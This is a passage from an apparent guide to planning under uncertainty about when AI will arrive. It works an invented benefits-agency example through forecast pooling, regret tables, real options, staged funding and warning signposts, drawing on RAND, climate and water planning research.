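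The agency also has to check what each forecast assumes. The 35% to 65% chance from Lifland and colleagues assumes no deliberate slowdown. A planner who thinks there is a one in four chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent arrival before 2028 should lower that range to between 26% and 49%.

### Adding the delay before use

The date when AI is forecast to pass the test is too early to use for planning, because the agency will then have to buy the system, get legal approval and connect it to its records. If this takes 12 months, the agency can be using the system within 18 months only if AI passes the test within 6.

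Suppose one forecaster gives these invented chances that AI will pass:

| Time from now | Chance that AI has passed |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 60% |
| 12 months | 75% |
| 18 months | 85% |
| 4 years | 90% |

With a 12-month delay, the chance of use within 18 months is 60%, although the chance of a pass by then is 85%. The chance of use within five years is 90%.

Uncertainty about the delay matters too. If it is equally likely to be 6 months or 18, the average is still 12 months, but the chance of use within 18 months falls to about 38%. This is because a 6-month delay leaves AI 12 months to pass the test, for a 75% chance, while an 18-month delay leaves no chance, since AI fails the test today. The agency might therefore learn more by asking its lawyers how long approval will take than by reading another forecast about AI.

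### Combining the forecasts

The agency divides the future into three periods, based on when it could be using AI that meets its standard. The early period is the first 18 months (to June 2028), the middle period runs from then to the five-year mark (December 2031), and the late period is everything after that. The middle period ends when the five-year software contract does.

It uses three sources, whose figures are invented and already include the delay:

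| Source | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster who extends trends in AI test results | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Panel of experienced forecasters | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Study of how public agencies adopted earlier software | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| **Average** | **30%** | **40%** | **30%** |

A simple average of the forecasts is hard to improve on. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, reports that equal weights often do better than sophisticated ones. Estimating the right weights takes a lot of past data, almost none of which exists for AI arrival dates, and errors in the weights can cancel out the benefit.

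The agency can still check whether the weights matter. The chance of early arrival rises to 38% if it counts the first source twice, and falls to 25% if it counts the third source twice. Whichever source gets double weight, each period still has at least a 25% chance, so the agency can't ignore any period.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes another way to combine forecasts, called logarithmic pooling, which multiplies the sources' probabilities for each period, takes a root and rescales the results to add up to 100%. For the agency this gives 26%, 45% and 28%, which is close to the simple average. The methods differ more when one source gives an outcome a very low probability. If the third source cut its chance of early arrival from 10% to 1% and moved the difference to the middle period, the simple average for early arrival would fall only from 30% to 27%, but the logarithmic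 result would fall from 26% to 14%. Logarithmic pooling is therefore risky for a planner who wants protection against early arrival, because one overconfident source could nearly rule it out.

Analysts can also average dates instead of probabilities. If one source gives 2028 and another gives 2048, the average is 2038, a year that may be unlikely according to both. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) reports mixed results on which approach is more accurate. *Forecasting* (2020) notes that averaging dates can give narrower and better calibrated ranges. For planning, though, averaging probabilities has the advantage of keeping both the early and late dates in the combined forecast.

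When sources disagree, combining them gives a wider range, which can be too wide if each source is already well calibrated. If the sources are overconfident, the extra width helps. AI forecasters have often been surprised, so a range that is somewhat too wide seems safer than one that is too narrow.

The agency can now tell its finance office that there is a 30% chance it will be using AI to draft appeals by June 2028 and a 70% chance by December 2031, which leaves a 30% chance that it will take longer. It should attach the test, the sources and the assumed delay to this forecast, so that colleagues can see what to change when new evidence arrives.

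### Whether to use probabilities at all

Some planners would stop before calculating the 30%. Sarma and colleagues advise against debating precise probabilities and recommend preparing for scenarios that are plausible, consequential and challenging. Defence planners, for example, prepare for a conflict over Taiwan even if they think it unlikely, without first agreeing on the odds.

The numbers can also look more accurate than they are. The agency's 30% is an average of three judgements, and different sources would have produced a different figure.

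But a planner without probabilities has no good way to decide how much to spend on each scenario. Sarma and colleagues themselves warn that pointing to a possible catastrophe can justify almost any amount of precaution. A planner who leaves out the numbers is also still judging how likely each scenario is, because someone who budgets nothing for early arrival is treating it as very unlikely.

A useful compromise is to work out how high a probability would have to be to change the decision. Suppose the right to leave the software contract early costs $150,000 and would save $1 million if AI arrived early. The right is worth buying if the chance of early arrival is above 15%. The agency's estimate stays above 15% whichever source it counts twice, so its managers can agree to buy without agreeing on a number. If the right cost $300,000, the threshold would be 30%, and the decision would depend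 on how the agency weighted its sources. The agency should then rely less on the estimate and more on how well it could cope with each outcome.

### Hedging against early arrival without betting on it

Hedging means giving something up to prepare better for early arrival while keeping a plan that works if AI comes late, whereas betting means relying on early arrival. Buying the right to leave the contract is a hedge, because the agency loses only $150,000 if AI is slow. Ending all training in appeals work is a bet, because the agency would have too few people to decide appeals if AI took ten years.

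Ord recommends that governments, academics and civil society hedge more. He would give early arrival somewhat more attention than its probability alone warrants, because it would come when people are least prepared. But he worries that some people who work on AI risk have gone beyond hedging and are betting on early dates.

People who bet on early arrival can also neglect how different the world may be if AI comes late. Ord notes that by 2035 the leading AI companies and the core technology could be different, and public feeling about AI could be much stronger. For the agency, late arrival could mean buying from a supplier, and under laws, that don't exist yet. It should therefore be wary of redesigning its appeals process around one company's current product, even if that product looks likely to pass the test next year.

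## Testing a plan against early, middle and late arrival

The benefits agency now has a probability for each period in which it might start using AI to draft appeal decisions. Its managers still have to choose a plan, and one that suits early arrival may lose a lot of money if AI arrives late. Two methods from the research organisation RAND can help them find where a plan would fail before they commit to it. Assumption-based planning needs only a written plan and some careful readers. Robust decision making also uses numbers, usually from a computer model.

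### Finding the assumptions behind a plan

RAND developed assumption-based planning for the US Army around the end of the Cold War, when no single future looked very likely any more. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, define an assumption as a statement about the future that underlies an organisation's plans. Planners list these assumptions and look for those that are both important and vulnerable. An assumption is important if the plan would have to change significantly without it, and vulnerable if a plausible event could make it false within the period the plan covers.

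Dewar's 2002 book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, uses the example of a romantic dinner on a restaurant patio. The plan assumes the guest is free, which is a vulnerable assumption for a first date but a fairly safe one for a spouse's birthday. If the car is unreliable, the planner can have it repaired, which Dewar calls a shaping action because it makes a breakdown less likely. Arranging to borrow a neighbour's car is a hedging action because it helps only if the car breaks down.

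The most useful assumptions to find are often unwritten. Dewar and colleagues studied a draft of the Army's future doctrine and agreed with its writers that it rested on 23 assumptions, eight of them unstated. One was that American long-range weapons would be effective, and the doctrine would have had serious problems if they weren't. Planners can find such assumptions by asking, for each choice in a plan, what would have to be true for it to be the right one.

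The agency's first idea is to rebuild its appeals process around AI now. (The details of all its plans are invented.)

| Assumption behind building now | Important? | Could it fail by the end of 2031? |
|---|---|---|
| AI will draft decisions to the agency's standard | Yes | Yes, if AI arrives late |
| The law will let officials sign decisions drafted by AI | Yes | Yes, a court could forbid it |
| The number of appeals will stay about the same | Yes | Yes, because applicants can use AI to write appeals |
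| Applicants will still have a right to appeal | Yes | Very unlikely |
| The agency will stay in its current offices | No | Yes |

The first three need attention. The third is easy to miss because the managers have been thinking about their own use of AI, not their applicants'. Waiting also depends on the assumption that the agency can buy and install a system quickly once good ones are on sale. Managers may overlook this assumption because waiting doesn't feel like a plan.

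There is little evidence about how well the method works. Dewar and colleagues admit that nobody can prove the value of a planning method in the short term, and they judge theirs by whether planners find it useful. In one case from Dewar's book, a review in late 2000 found that a manufacturer's plans seemed to assume the economic boom would continue, which surprised the head of planning. The downturn came before the company had finished thinking about the problem, so the review gave it some warning but little time to prepare.

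### Starting with the plan instead of the prediction

Robust decision making is designed to work out how much harm each failed assumption would do, and what would happen if several failed together, which a list of weak assumptions doesn't show. It aims for a *robust plan*, which does acceptably well across many possible futures, though it may not be the best in any of them.

Planners more often predict the future and choose the best plan for it. This can go badly even when they get the general type of event right. An influenza pandemic was at the top of Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020. But *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) notes that the preparations did not allow for a disease spread by people without symptoms, as COVID-19 was.

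Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, recommend working in the opposite direction, from a plan to the futures in which it would fail. There are four steps:

1. The people involved agree on their goals, the plans to compare and the things they are unsure about.
2. Analysts calculate how each plan would perform in hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of assumptions.
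3. They look for the conditions that separate the futures where a plan fails from those where it succeeds.
4. They compare the plans, redesign the promising ones and test them again.

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water supplier in southern California, used this method to test a plan it had written in 2005. The plan called for using 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water, but it left out climate change. RAND tested it in 200 futures that ran to 2030, with different assumptions about the climate, the price of imported water and the supplier's ability to meet its own targets. The supplier counted the plan as a failure if the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the original estimate. The plan failed in nearly 120 of the 200 futures.

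A combination of three conditions caused most of these failures: rainfall dropped by at least 10%, the amount of rain soaking into underground reserves dropped by at least 3%, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. The plan did reasonably well unless all three happened.

The supplier then tested keeping the same first steps but checking every five years whether supply was falling behind demand, and investing more when the gap became too wide. This reduced the number of failures to about 30. Adding more recycling and more storage for dry years at the start reduced it to 25, and the supplier chose this version. Making every proposed improvement at once would have prevented almost all the failures but been harder to carry out.

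RAND developed the method and reported these results, which come from a model. Failing in 120 of 200 futures doesn't mean a 60% chance of failure, because nobody knew how likely each future was. But the supplier learned which conditions to prepare for. According to Lempert and colleagues, the work also helped build support among customers who doubted climate change, since they could accept a flexible plan without accepting a climate forecast.

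A larger 2012 study tested plans for the Colorado River, which supplies water to nearly 40 million people, against 23,508 possible futures. In follow-up work, continuing current management did worst of the plans in dry futures, and carrying out every proposed project did worst in wet ones. Plans that added projects only as conditions worsened were more balanced.

The federal government used the same approach for the river's post-2026 operating rules. Analysts ran each option through 400 possible sequences of river flow, according to RiverWare (2026). The Bureau of Reclamation, which manages the dams, did not assign probabilities to the flows because scientists don't agree on how likely they are. Testing can also show that none of the available plans is robust. The Bureau's *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations DEIS* (2026) warns that in the driest futures, even unprecedented cuts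 in water use might not stabilise the reservoirs.

### A first attempt in AI policy

Mengesha and colleagues applied the principles of robust decision making to government preparations for AI crises. They wrote 28 scenarios about loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. They made the scenarios as different as possible, for example by varying whether anyone intended the harm, rather than choosing the most likely ones. They also listed 65 government capabilities, such as containing an AI that is already in use, and began rating how much each would help in each scenario.

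They then ranked the capabilities under several decision rules, such as counting only those that had no substitute. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came near the top under most rules. The main exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to change the course of a crisis. Mobilising institutions met that standard in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing an AI in use.

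If the pattern holds, officials could agree on some first steps without agreeing on the odds of each crisis or on how much risk to accept. But the team had rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, at most twice each, and puts little weight on the ranking. A ranking can also be misleading when capabilities depend on one another. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13, so a government that acquired only the top five could still fail. The study is mostly about which crises might happen, rather than when AI will arrive, so a planner worried about timing can use its method but not its results.

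### The agency's three plans

The agency can do its own test with three futures and no computer model. It starts with two plans. It could buy a system and reorganise its staff this year, or wait until other agencies have bought finished products.

If the agency builds now and AI arrives late, it will have paid for a system it can't use. Waiting avoids that risk, but if AI arrives early, the agency will have to pay for a rushed installation while appeals that applicants wrote with AI pile up.

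The managers find that most of the loss from building now comes from buying the system and reorganising staff before AI has passed the agency's test. In a third, staged plan, the agency would organise its files and connect its records now, and pay for the rest only when AI is close to passing.

The next table shows each plan's yield (savings minus costs over ten years) in millions of dollars. The yields are invented. The agency got the probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30% by averaging its three sources.

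| Plan | Early | Middle | Late | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 60 | 25 | −30 | 19 |
| Wait | 5 | 15 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Staged | 42 | 22 | −6 | 19.6 |

To get the expected value, the agency multiplies each yield by its probability and adds the results. For the staged plan, this is 0.3 × 42 + 0.4 × 22 − 0.3 × 6 = 19.6.

A planner can also compare the plans by *regret*, which is how much less a plan yields in a given future than the best available plan would have. If AI arrives early, for example, waiting yields $5 million and building now yields $60 million, so waiting has a regret of $55 million.

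| Plan | Regret if early | Regret if middle | Regret if late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Wait | 55 | 10 | 0 | 55 |
| Staged | 18 | 3 | 6 | 18 |

One common rule is to choose the plan whose largest regret is smallest, which here is the staged plan. The rule needs no probabilities. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) uses it to choose a climate policy when experts can't agree on which economic model is right.

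The staged plan isn't the best in any of the three futures, but it is never far behind. It has the highest expected value, though its lead over building now is only $0.6 million, much less than the likely error in the yields. If building too soon lost $28 million instead of $30 million, the two plans would tie. The difference between the plans in the late case matters more, because an agency that could absorb a $30 million loss might reasonably build now, but one that would have to cut services to pay for it should prefer the staged plan.

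A more cautious rule is to choose the plan whose worst outcome is least bad. This favours waiting, which never loses money. But *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of methods used in climate economics, says this rule often gives results that are too conservative. Here it would avoid a possible loss of $6 million, but if AI arrived early it would give up $37 million. The review also finds that no method for deep uncertainty gives policymakers a single robust answer, so the managers still have to decide which losses they can accept.

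### Which choices depend on the forecast

Some managers will not trust the 30% estimate for early arrival. As with the right to leave the software contract, the agency can work out what probability would change its choice. It keeps the chance of middle arrival at 40% and moves the rest between early and late. If *p* is the chance of early arrival, the expected values in millions of dollars are:

- build now: 90*p* − 8
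- wait: 5*p* + 6
- staged: 48*p* + 5.2

Building now overtakes the staged plan once *p* is above about 31%. The staged plan beats waiting unless *p* is below about 2%.

The choice between building now and the staged plan therefore depends heavily on the forecast, and the agency's estimate is almost exactly at the 31% threshold where the better plan changes. If the agency gives double weight to the forecaster who extends trends in test results, building now is better on average, at $24.4 million against $22.5 million. If it gives double weight to the study of earlier software, the staged plan is better, at $17.2 million against $14.5 million. More forecasting could help the agency choose, although neither plan is much better on average near the threshold.

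The choice between waiting and the staged plan depends much less on the forecast. The staged plan has the higher expected value under each of the agency's three sources, even the one that gives late arrival a 50% chance, so the managers can reject waiting this year without agreeing on dates.

The 2% threshold assumes a 40% chance of middle arrival, which makes the case against waiting look stronger than it is. Someone who gives early arrival 5%, middle arrival 15% and late arrival 80% would do better to wait, because waiting would have an expected value of $2.5 million, compared with $0.6 million for the staged plan. A manager who wants to wait should be ready to defend similar odds.

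Sarma and colleagues similarly separate investments that are useful whenever advanced AI arrives from strategies that make sense only on a particular timeline. They advise decision-makers to say openly which of their policies depend on a date. The agency could do this for each part of its plan. Well-organised files would help caseworkers even if AI never passed the test, but an AI drafting system would not.

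### Weaknesses and remedies

The results depend on which scenarios the planners include. Mengesha and colleagues point out that 12 of the 15 scenarios behind a US list of emergency capabilities involved terrorism, which skewed the list towards that threat. Refusing to assign probabilities doesn't solve the problem, because if every scenario counts equally, including more of one kind gives that kind more weight. Mengesha and colleagues' own scenarios fit a world of rapid AI progress better than a slow one.

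Leaving out one uncertainty can reverse an analysis's conclusion. In 2007 the US Congress was considering whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, but they assumed that after a large attack Congress would pay nothing to owners without insurance. RAND varied this assumption and 16 others, as Lempert and colleagues describe, and found that the guarantee would save taxpayers money at almost any other level of compensation.

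In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Model-based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, the post's author accepts that the choice of futures can be arbitrary but says there are methods for selecting relevant ones. Mengesha and colleagues, for instance, decided which features to vary before they wrote their scenarios, so that readers could see what the scenarios left out. This makes bias easier to spot but doesn't remove it. The agency could also ask the union and the finance office to add futures of their own.

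Minimising the largest regret has a different weakness, because one extreme case can decide the result. Suppose a manager adds a future in which AI arrives early and the number of appeals triples, where building now yields $120 million and the staged plan yields $80 million. The largest regret from the staged plan rises to $40 million, while the largest regret from building now stays at $30 million. The rule then favours building now, however unlikely the new future is.

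Adding a bad plan can have the same effect. A reckless version of building now might earn $95 million if AI arrived early and lose $100 million if it arrived late. Nobody would choose it, but it would raise the largest regret to $53 million for the staged plan and $35 million for building now, which would reverse their order.

It is therefore safer to use regret to find the case that decides the result, and then ask how likely that case would have to be to justify that result. If the tripling of appeals has a 1% chance, taken from the 30% for early arrival, the staged plan still has a slightly higher expected value ($20 million against $19.6 million). Analysts can also count the futures in which each plan's regret stays below an agreed limit, which reduces the influence of a single extreme regret.

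Large studies are also slow. According to the *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations Final EIS* (2026), it took two and a half years to develop the options for the river with the people affected. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that rating all the capabilities in their study would take thousands of expert judgements. Leading AI forecasts have changed greatly within three months, so a two-year study could be out of date before it is finished.

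Without a model, the water supplier would probably not have discovered that its plan failed only when three conditions occurred together. A model is worth the time when a decision is expensive and hard to reverse, and many uncertainties affect one another. For most other decisions, a table is enough to start with.

### A version for one afternoon

A team of four or five people can do a useful test with a whiteboard:

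1. Write the plan on one page, and next to each choice write what would have to be true for it to be right.
2. Mark the assumptions that are both important and vulnerable. Show the list to an outsider and say that these are all the team could think of. Dewar reports that some of the most critical hidden assumptions come to light this way.
3. Draw a table with a row for each plan, including waiting, and columns for early, middle and late arrival. Add a column for each marked assumption that could fail for reasons other than timing.
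4. Estimate what each plan would yield in each future, writing down the reason before the number.
5. Find the worst result for the favoured plan and redesign the plan to make that result tolerable.
6. Calculate the regrets, and work out how far the probabilities would have to move to change the choice.

If the team can't estimate yields in money, it can rate each result as good, tolerable or bad. Mengesha and colleagues also used three-point scales, because they had so few raters that they preferred a reliable ranking to finer but less reliable scores. A team with only an hour can stop after the second step, since Dewar and colleagues found that even a partial exercise helped people think differently about uncertainty.

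For the agency, one of the extra columns would be a court ruling that bans decisions drafted by AI. If the agency had built now, it could then lose most of the money it spent, even if AI arrived early. It would lose less under the staged plan because it would still have better records. Even accurate forecasts of AI capability would not have shown the managers this problem, but they can start dealing with it now by asking their lawyers how likely such a ruling is.

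## Deciding what to commit to now and what to defer

Under the staged plan, the agency puts off its largest payments until AI is close to passing its test. Its managers still have to decide which work belongs in the first stage. Some jobs have to begin long before AI is ready, and some purchases would waste money if AI took another ten years.

### Three questions about each step

A planner can sort most steps by asking three questions:

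1. Can the organisation undo the step cheaply?
2. Is the step's *lead time*, the time from deciding on it to the moment it takes effect, longer than the warning the organisation is likely to get?
3. Does the step pay off whenever the capability arrives?

An organisation can start now on steps that are useful no matter when AI arrives. Steps that are easy to undo also need little forecasting, because a mistake does little harm. The remaining steps are hard to undo and useful only if AI arrives at the right time. The organisation should defer these if it will have enough warning to carry them out later. If it won't, it has to find a way to act faster when the time comes.

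The agency expects about three months' warning that AI is going to pass its test. (This figure and those in the table are invented.)

| Step | Easy to undo? | Lead time | Pays whenever AI arrives? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organise case files and connect records | No | 10 months | Yes, caseworkers find documents faster | Start now |
| Get legal authority to use AI drafts | Yes, the agency need not use it | 12 months | No, but it costs little | Start now |
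| Let ten caseworkers try a drafting tool | Yes | 1 month | No | Start when there is something to learn |
| Buy the full drafting system | No | 12 months from scratch | No | Pay for the right to buy it later |
| Stop training appeals caseworkers | No, rebuilding takes years | None | No | Defer |

Climate planners sort their choices in a similar way. *Strategies to adapt to an uncertain climate change*, a paper on infrastructure, recommends steps that help even if the climate stays the same, reversible choices, safety margins in new construction and shorter planning periods. Hallegatte (2010) gives examples of the first three. Better building standards help in most climates. Strict limits on where people can build are easier to reverse than housing, since a city can open land later but can't easily remove a neighbourhood. Copenhagen's drains have a safety margin because extra capacity is cheap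 to add during construction.

Sarma and colleagues list three investments that help in every scenario: technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, and ways of tracking trends. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if AI arrives soon, and a wait-and-see policy on jobs only if it arrives late. Managers may be tempted to count their favourite projects as useful in every scenario. They can check by asking whether they would still fund a project if AI took fifteen years to arrive.

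### Paying to keep a choice open

An *option* is the right, bought in advance, to take an action later without being obliged to. Marchau and colleagues describe a multi-storey car park based on a real design in England. The conventional design had a fixed number of floors, chosen to suit forecast demand. The alternative had fewer floors but stronger columns and foundations, so the owner could add floors later if enough drivers came. Analysts tested both designs in thousands of simulated futures.

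| Result, in $ millions | Fixed design | Smaller design with room to grow |
|---|---|---|
| Initial cost | 21.7 | 18.1 |
| Worst outcome | −18.0 | −13.1 |
| Average outcome | 3.5 | 10.5 |
| Best outcome | 8.3 | 29.8 |

The flexible design needed stronger columns, which cost extra but let the owner add floors later. It was still cheaper to build at first because it had fewer floors, and it made more money in simulations where demand was high because the owner could expand. However, the simulated owner always added floors when demand passed a set level, and a real one might hesitate or run out of money.

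The agency has a similar choice about a three-year contract for an AI drafting system. On its combined forecast, the capability has about a 50% chance of arriving during the contract.

Committing now costs $20 million and pays $50 million if the capability arrives. Alternatively, the agency could pay a supplier $2 million to hold a place and a price, then pay another $22 million only if AI passes the test. It would start using the system about five months later than if it had committed, which cuts the payoff to $45 million. It could also pay nothing now and start from scratch after AI passes. That would take 12 months and cut the payoff to $38 million, if the price were still $22 million. (All these figures are invented, and they cover only this contract, not the whole ten-year plan.)

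| Choice, in $ millions | Result if AI arrives | Result if it doesn't | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit now | 30 | −20 | 5 |
| Buy the option | 21 | −2 | 9.5 |
| Wait without an option | 16 | 0 | 8 |

The option has the highest expected value, mainly because it avoids spending $20 million on a system that might not work. Its expected value is only $1.5 million higher than that of waiting without buying it, so the agency should pay no more than $3.5 million for it.

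A long enough delay would make committing now the better choice. If the payoff after deferring fell below $36 million, the option to defer would be worth less than the $5 million from committing now. Each month of delay costs $1 million in this example, so that would take more than 14 months. Committing now is also better if the chance of arrival is above two in three. The forecaster who extends trends in AI test results puts the chance slightly above that, so a manager who trusts that forecaster has a reasonable case for signing now.

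### Releasing money as assumptions are tested

An organisation can also fund a project in stages, using each stage to check whether the next is worth funding. Business strategy researchers Rita McGrath and Ian MacMillan introduced a method for this, called discovery-driven planning, in a 1995 article. McGrath (2015) recalls in *July 2015 Newsletter* that the article discussed the botched launch of Euro Disney and worked through the Japanese soap-maker Kao's move into floppy disks.

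Conventional plans count as successful when results match the projections. McGrath (2008), in *Discovery Driven Planning*, argues that this makes people defend their projections when they should be learning. Companies then treat guesses as facts and spend all the money at once, as the online grocer Webvan did, ending in a $1.5 billion write-off. Cooper, McGrath and MacMillan instead define success as the most useful learning for the least money.

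The planner starts with the required result and works backwards. McGrath uses the example of a writer who wants to earn $100,000 a year from a newsletter that costs $10 a month. After fees of about 16%, the writer needs 992 subscribers. If one visitor in five subscribes, that takes about 5,000 visitors. The writer can test that rate cheaply by offering a free newsletter and then asking its readers to pay. If only 2% do, the plan needs about 50,000 readers, and the writer learns this before giving up a job.

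The agency can work backwards from its $50 million payoff in the same way. Suppose that payoff requires the system to draft 100,000 appeals over its lifetime and save $500 on each. If senior staff take so long to check the drafts that the system saves only $300 per appeal, the payoff falls to $30 million, and committing now has an expected value of minus $5 million. The agency should therefore find out how long checking takes before it pays for much else.

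It could release the money in three steps (again invented):

| Assumption to test | Test | Money released if it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Officials may sign decisions drafted by AI | Written advice from the agency's lawyers | $0.5 million to prepare the contract and the technical connections |
| Checking a draft is much quicker than writing one | Timed trial on closed appeals | $1.5 million for the supplier's option |
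| AI drafts meet the agency's standard | The agency's own test | $22 million for the system |

If the first or second assumption fails, the agency has spent at most $0.5 million plus the cost of the tests. It should write the assumptions down, because people forget them quickly. McGrath cites research by Russ Ackoff finding that an average company forgot half the assumptions behind an important decision in about six weeks.

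A Fortune (2016) article recommends the same approach for public policy, because policies also rest on assumptions about cause and effect. But much of the case for the method comes from its inventors, who often illustrate it with famous failures. Those examples don't show how many projects succeeded after an early, full commitment.

### Work that cannot wait

Some steps take so long that an organisation has to start them before it has good evidence about timing. In Forethought's essay, Ord lists several in AI safety and governance, including founding a research field or an organisation, writing a book, completing a PhD, training students and rising to a senior job in government.

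Ord argues that long projects can be worth starting despite the common objection that AI will arrive before they have an effect. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect and gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving by then, which leaves the book with 80% of the value it would otherwise have. For someone who put the chance at 70%, the book would keep only 30% of its value, so it would beat a quick project only if it would otherwise be worth more than three times as much. Ord thinks differences that large are common, and guesses that a project needing five to ten years would still be a person's best option about half the time.

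Ord expects more people to work on AI safety and governance later. Direct work is therefore more valuable now, while few people are doing it, which is another reason to favour quick work. In some cases this reason matters more than the risk of finishing too late.

New caseworkers need about two years (an invented figure) before they can decide difficult appeals, and the agency can't hire many experienced ones at short notice. If it expects AI soon, it could train somewhat fewer people each year, but it will still need experienced people to check AI drafts.

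Cleaning the data takes time because somebody has to find missing documents, correct dates and record why each past appeal succeeded or failed. The agency can't do much of this in three months, however good the AI is. Before connecting an AI system to applicants' medical and financial records, the agency also needs to control what the system can read and change, and set up a log of what it does.

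Legal authority is slow to get because other people have to agree to it. The agency should ask for rules that say who is responsible for a decision and how an applicant can challenge it, without tying them to any one product.

Sarma and colleagues say that governments can hold off on most help for workers until AI visibly affects jobs or wages, but need to start building the systems for delivering it now. Retraining programmes, better unemployment insurance and benefits that people keep when they change jobs all take years to legislate and set up. If job losses came suddenly, a government that hadn't started this work would have no quick way to help.

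Organisations can sometimes shorten a lead time instead of starting early. During the Iraq war, the Pentagon took more than two years to act on a request for vehicles that could withstand roadside bombs, although the main types of bomb had appeared by 2005. Much of the delay came from disagreement over whether to buy the vehicles. The agency could avoid a similar argument by getting its finance office to approve the $22 million now, to be spent only if AI passes the test.

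### Preparing too early and preparing too late

Many people argue that planners should prepare for AI to arrive early because being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too soon. Sarma and colleagues present both sides of this argument.

If AI transforms society in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, companies could release dangerous systems without safeguards, and governments could respond with chaotic regulation. If it takes until 2050, those who prepared early will have trained experts and built ways of testing AI sooner than necessary, but both are useful anyway, so little effort seems wasted.

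The opposing argument is that early preparation has drawbacks that are harder to see. Money spent on a speculative future can't be spent on present problems. Rules written too soon may favour large companies that can afford to comply, restrict open models or make it harder to use AI to defend against attacks. They may also discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions lost as a result. Officials may give these drawbacks too little weight because a disaster after inadequate preparation would be more obvious.

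Sarma and colleagues prefer actions that help in every scenario, but some steps help only if AI arrives at a certain time. For each of those, the planner has to compare the downside of committing now with the downside of deferring, since either can be larger.

For the drafting contract, preparing too early is the more expensive mistake. The agency loses $20 million if it commits and AI doesn't arrive, while the delay costs $12 million if it waits without an option and AI does arrive. Hallegatte describes a similar loss in climate planning, where a city adapts its buildings early and can't recover the money when it later learns that it prepared for the wrong climate.

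For forged documents, preparing too late is worse. Suppose it costs $1 million a year to check applicants' payslips and medical letters directly with the people who issued them, and a wave of convincing forgeries would cost $15 million before the agency could set up such checks. If the checks would prevent that loss, they are worth buying when the chance of a wave that year is above about 7%. (These figures are invented too.)

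The agency can therefore prepare its fraud defences for AI capabilities to arrive early, and wait for better evidence before buying a drafting system, without contradicting itself. Sarma and colleagues similarly advise governments to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines for dangerous capabilities, because a model that can help someone design a pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, even if nobody can buy it yet.

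### How flexibility goes wrong

Small first payments save money only if the organisation is willing to stop funding a project. *Real Options Logic Revisited*, a study of product innovation, found that companies that funded projects in stages had higher sales of new products. Small initial commitments were linked to better results only when companies also moved money between projects. Companies that made large commitments and left the money in place also did well. These are correlations among companies and may not hold for a public agency, but they suggest that an organisation that never cancels projects gains little from starting small.

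*What Is Not a Real Option* (Adner and Levinthal, 2004) explains why projects are hard to stop. A trial can show that a project works, but not that it would never work with more time, more money or different customers. Senior managers may see one project among many, while the people running it have their careers at stake. At one technology company, managers spoke of a "death row" of projects that everyone had agreed to end but that kept going.

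Formal checkpoints don't always help. *Stage-Gate Escalation*, a study of the phone maker Sony Ericsson, found that early business cases were too uncertain to disprove. Better information came later, but by then staff were concentrating on finishing the product and were less interested in revising its business case. When they did revise a case downwards, the extra attention this drew from the organisation seemed to make cancellation less likely.

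AI pilots are especially hard to end because supporters can always say that the next model will fix the problems, and they may be right. Suppose the agency sometimes accepts this argument when AI fails the test, buys the system anyway, and gets nothing for its $22 million. If it does so in more than about 41% of such cases, the option is worth less than committing now.

An unreliable test causes a similar problem. *Toward a behavioral theory of real options*, which models decisions based on unclear signals, finds that greater uncertainty can make commitment better than flexibility. If the agency's test were wrong 20% of the time, whether or not the AI was good enough, the option's expected value would fall from $9.5 million to $5 million, the same as committing. The agency could therefore gain more from a better test than from a cheaper option.

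Adner and Levinthal suggest strict deadlines, milestones and limits on what a project may try, although these may lead an organisation to abandon a project just as it discovers a different, valuable use for it. They think options suit well-defined investments better than open-ended exploration. A contract to draft appeals is well defined, but a project to "explore AI" has no point at which it has clearly failed. The agency can make a strict deadline less harmful by keeping the pilot's test when it ends the pilot. It can then check the next model without keeping a whole team in place.

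Fees for unused options can also add up. At the agency's prices, the right to buy the drafting system is worth $2 million only if the chance of using it is above about 9%, even if the alternative is never buying the system. If the supplier offers to renew the option after three years, the agency should recalculate the option's value and ignore the fee it has already paid. An option can still be worth buying even if it is never used. Marchau and colleagues compare options to car insurance, which costs most drivers more than they get back but protects them from a loss they couldn't afford.

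Deferral can also become an excuse for avoiding a difficult decision. For each step it defers, the agency should write down the latest date on which it could start and still be ready in time. For example, if it wants legal authority by June 2028 and getting it takes 12 months, it has to apply by June 2027, regardless of the forecasts at that point.

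## Choosing warning signs and the actions they set off

The agency expects only about three months' warning that AI will pass its appeals test, which is shorter than most of the lead times in its plan. It can get more warning by watching for an earlier stage of progress, and it can decide now what to do when AI reaches that stage.

*Adapt or Perish* (Walker, 2015) calls the information that planners watch a *signpost* and the level at which they should act a *trigger*. A car's fuel gauge is a signpost, and a driver who fills up whenever it drops to a quarter has set a trigger. The right level for that trigger depends on how far away the next petrol station is.

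### Asking how a plan fails before asking when

In 2006 the Netherlands got a new set of national climate scenarios, and planners had to update every water plan that relied on the old ones. Dutch researchers then developed a way of planning that depends less on any particular forecast, now called dynamic adaptive policy pathways. It should suit AI, where leading forecasts have moved by a year or more within months. The planning, which comes before anyone carries out the plan and monitors it, can be broken into six steps:

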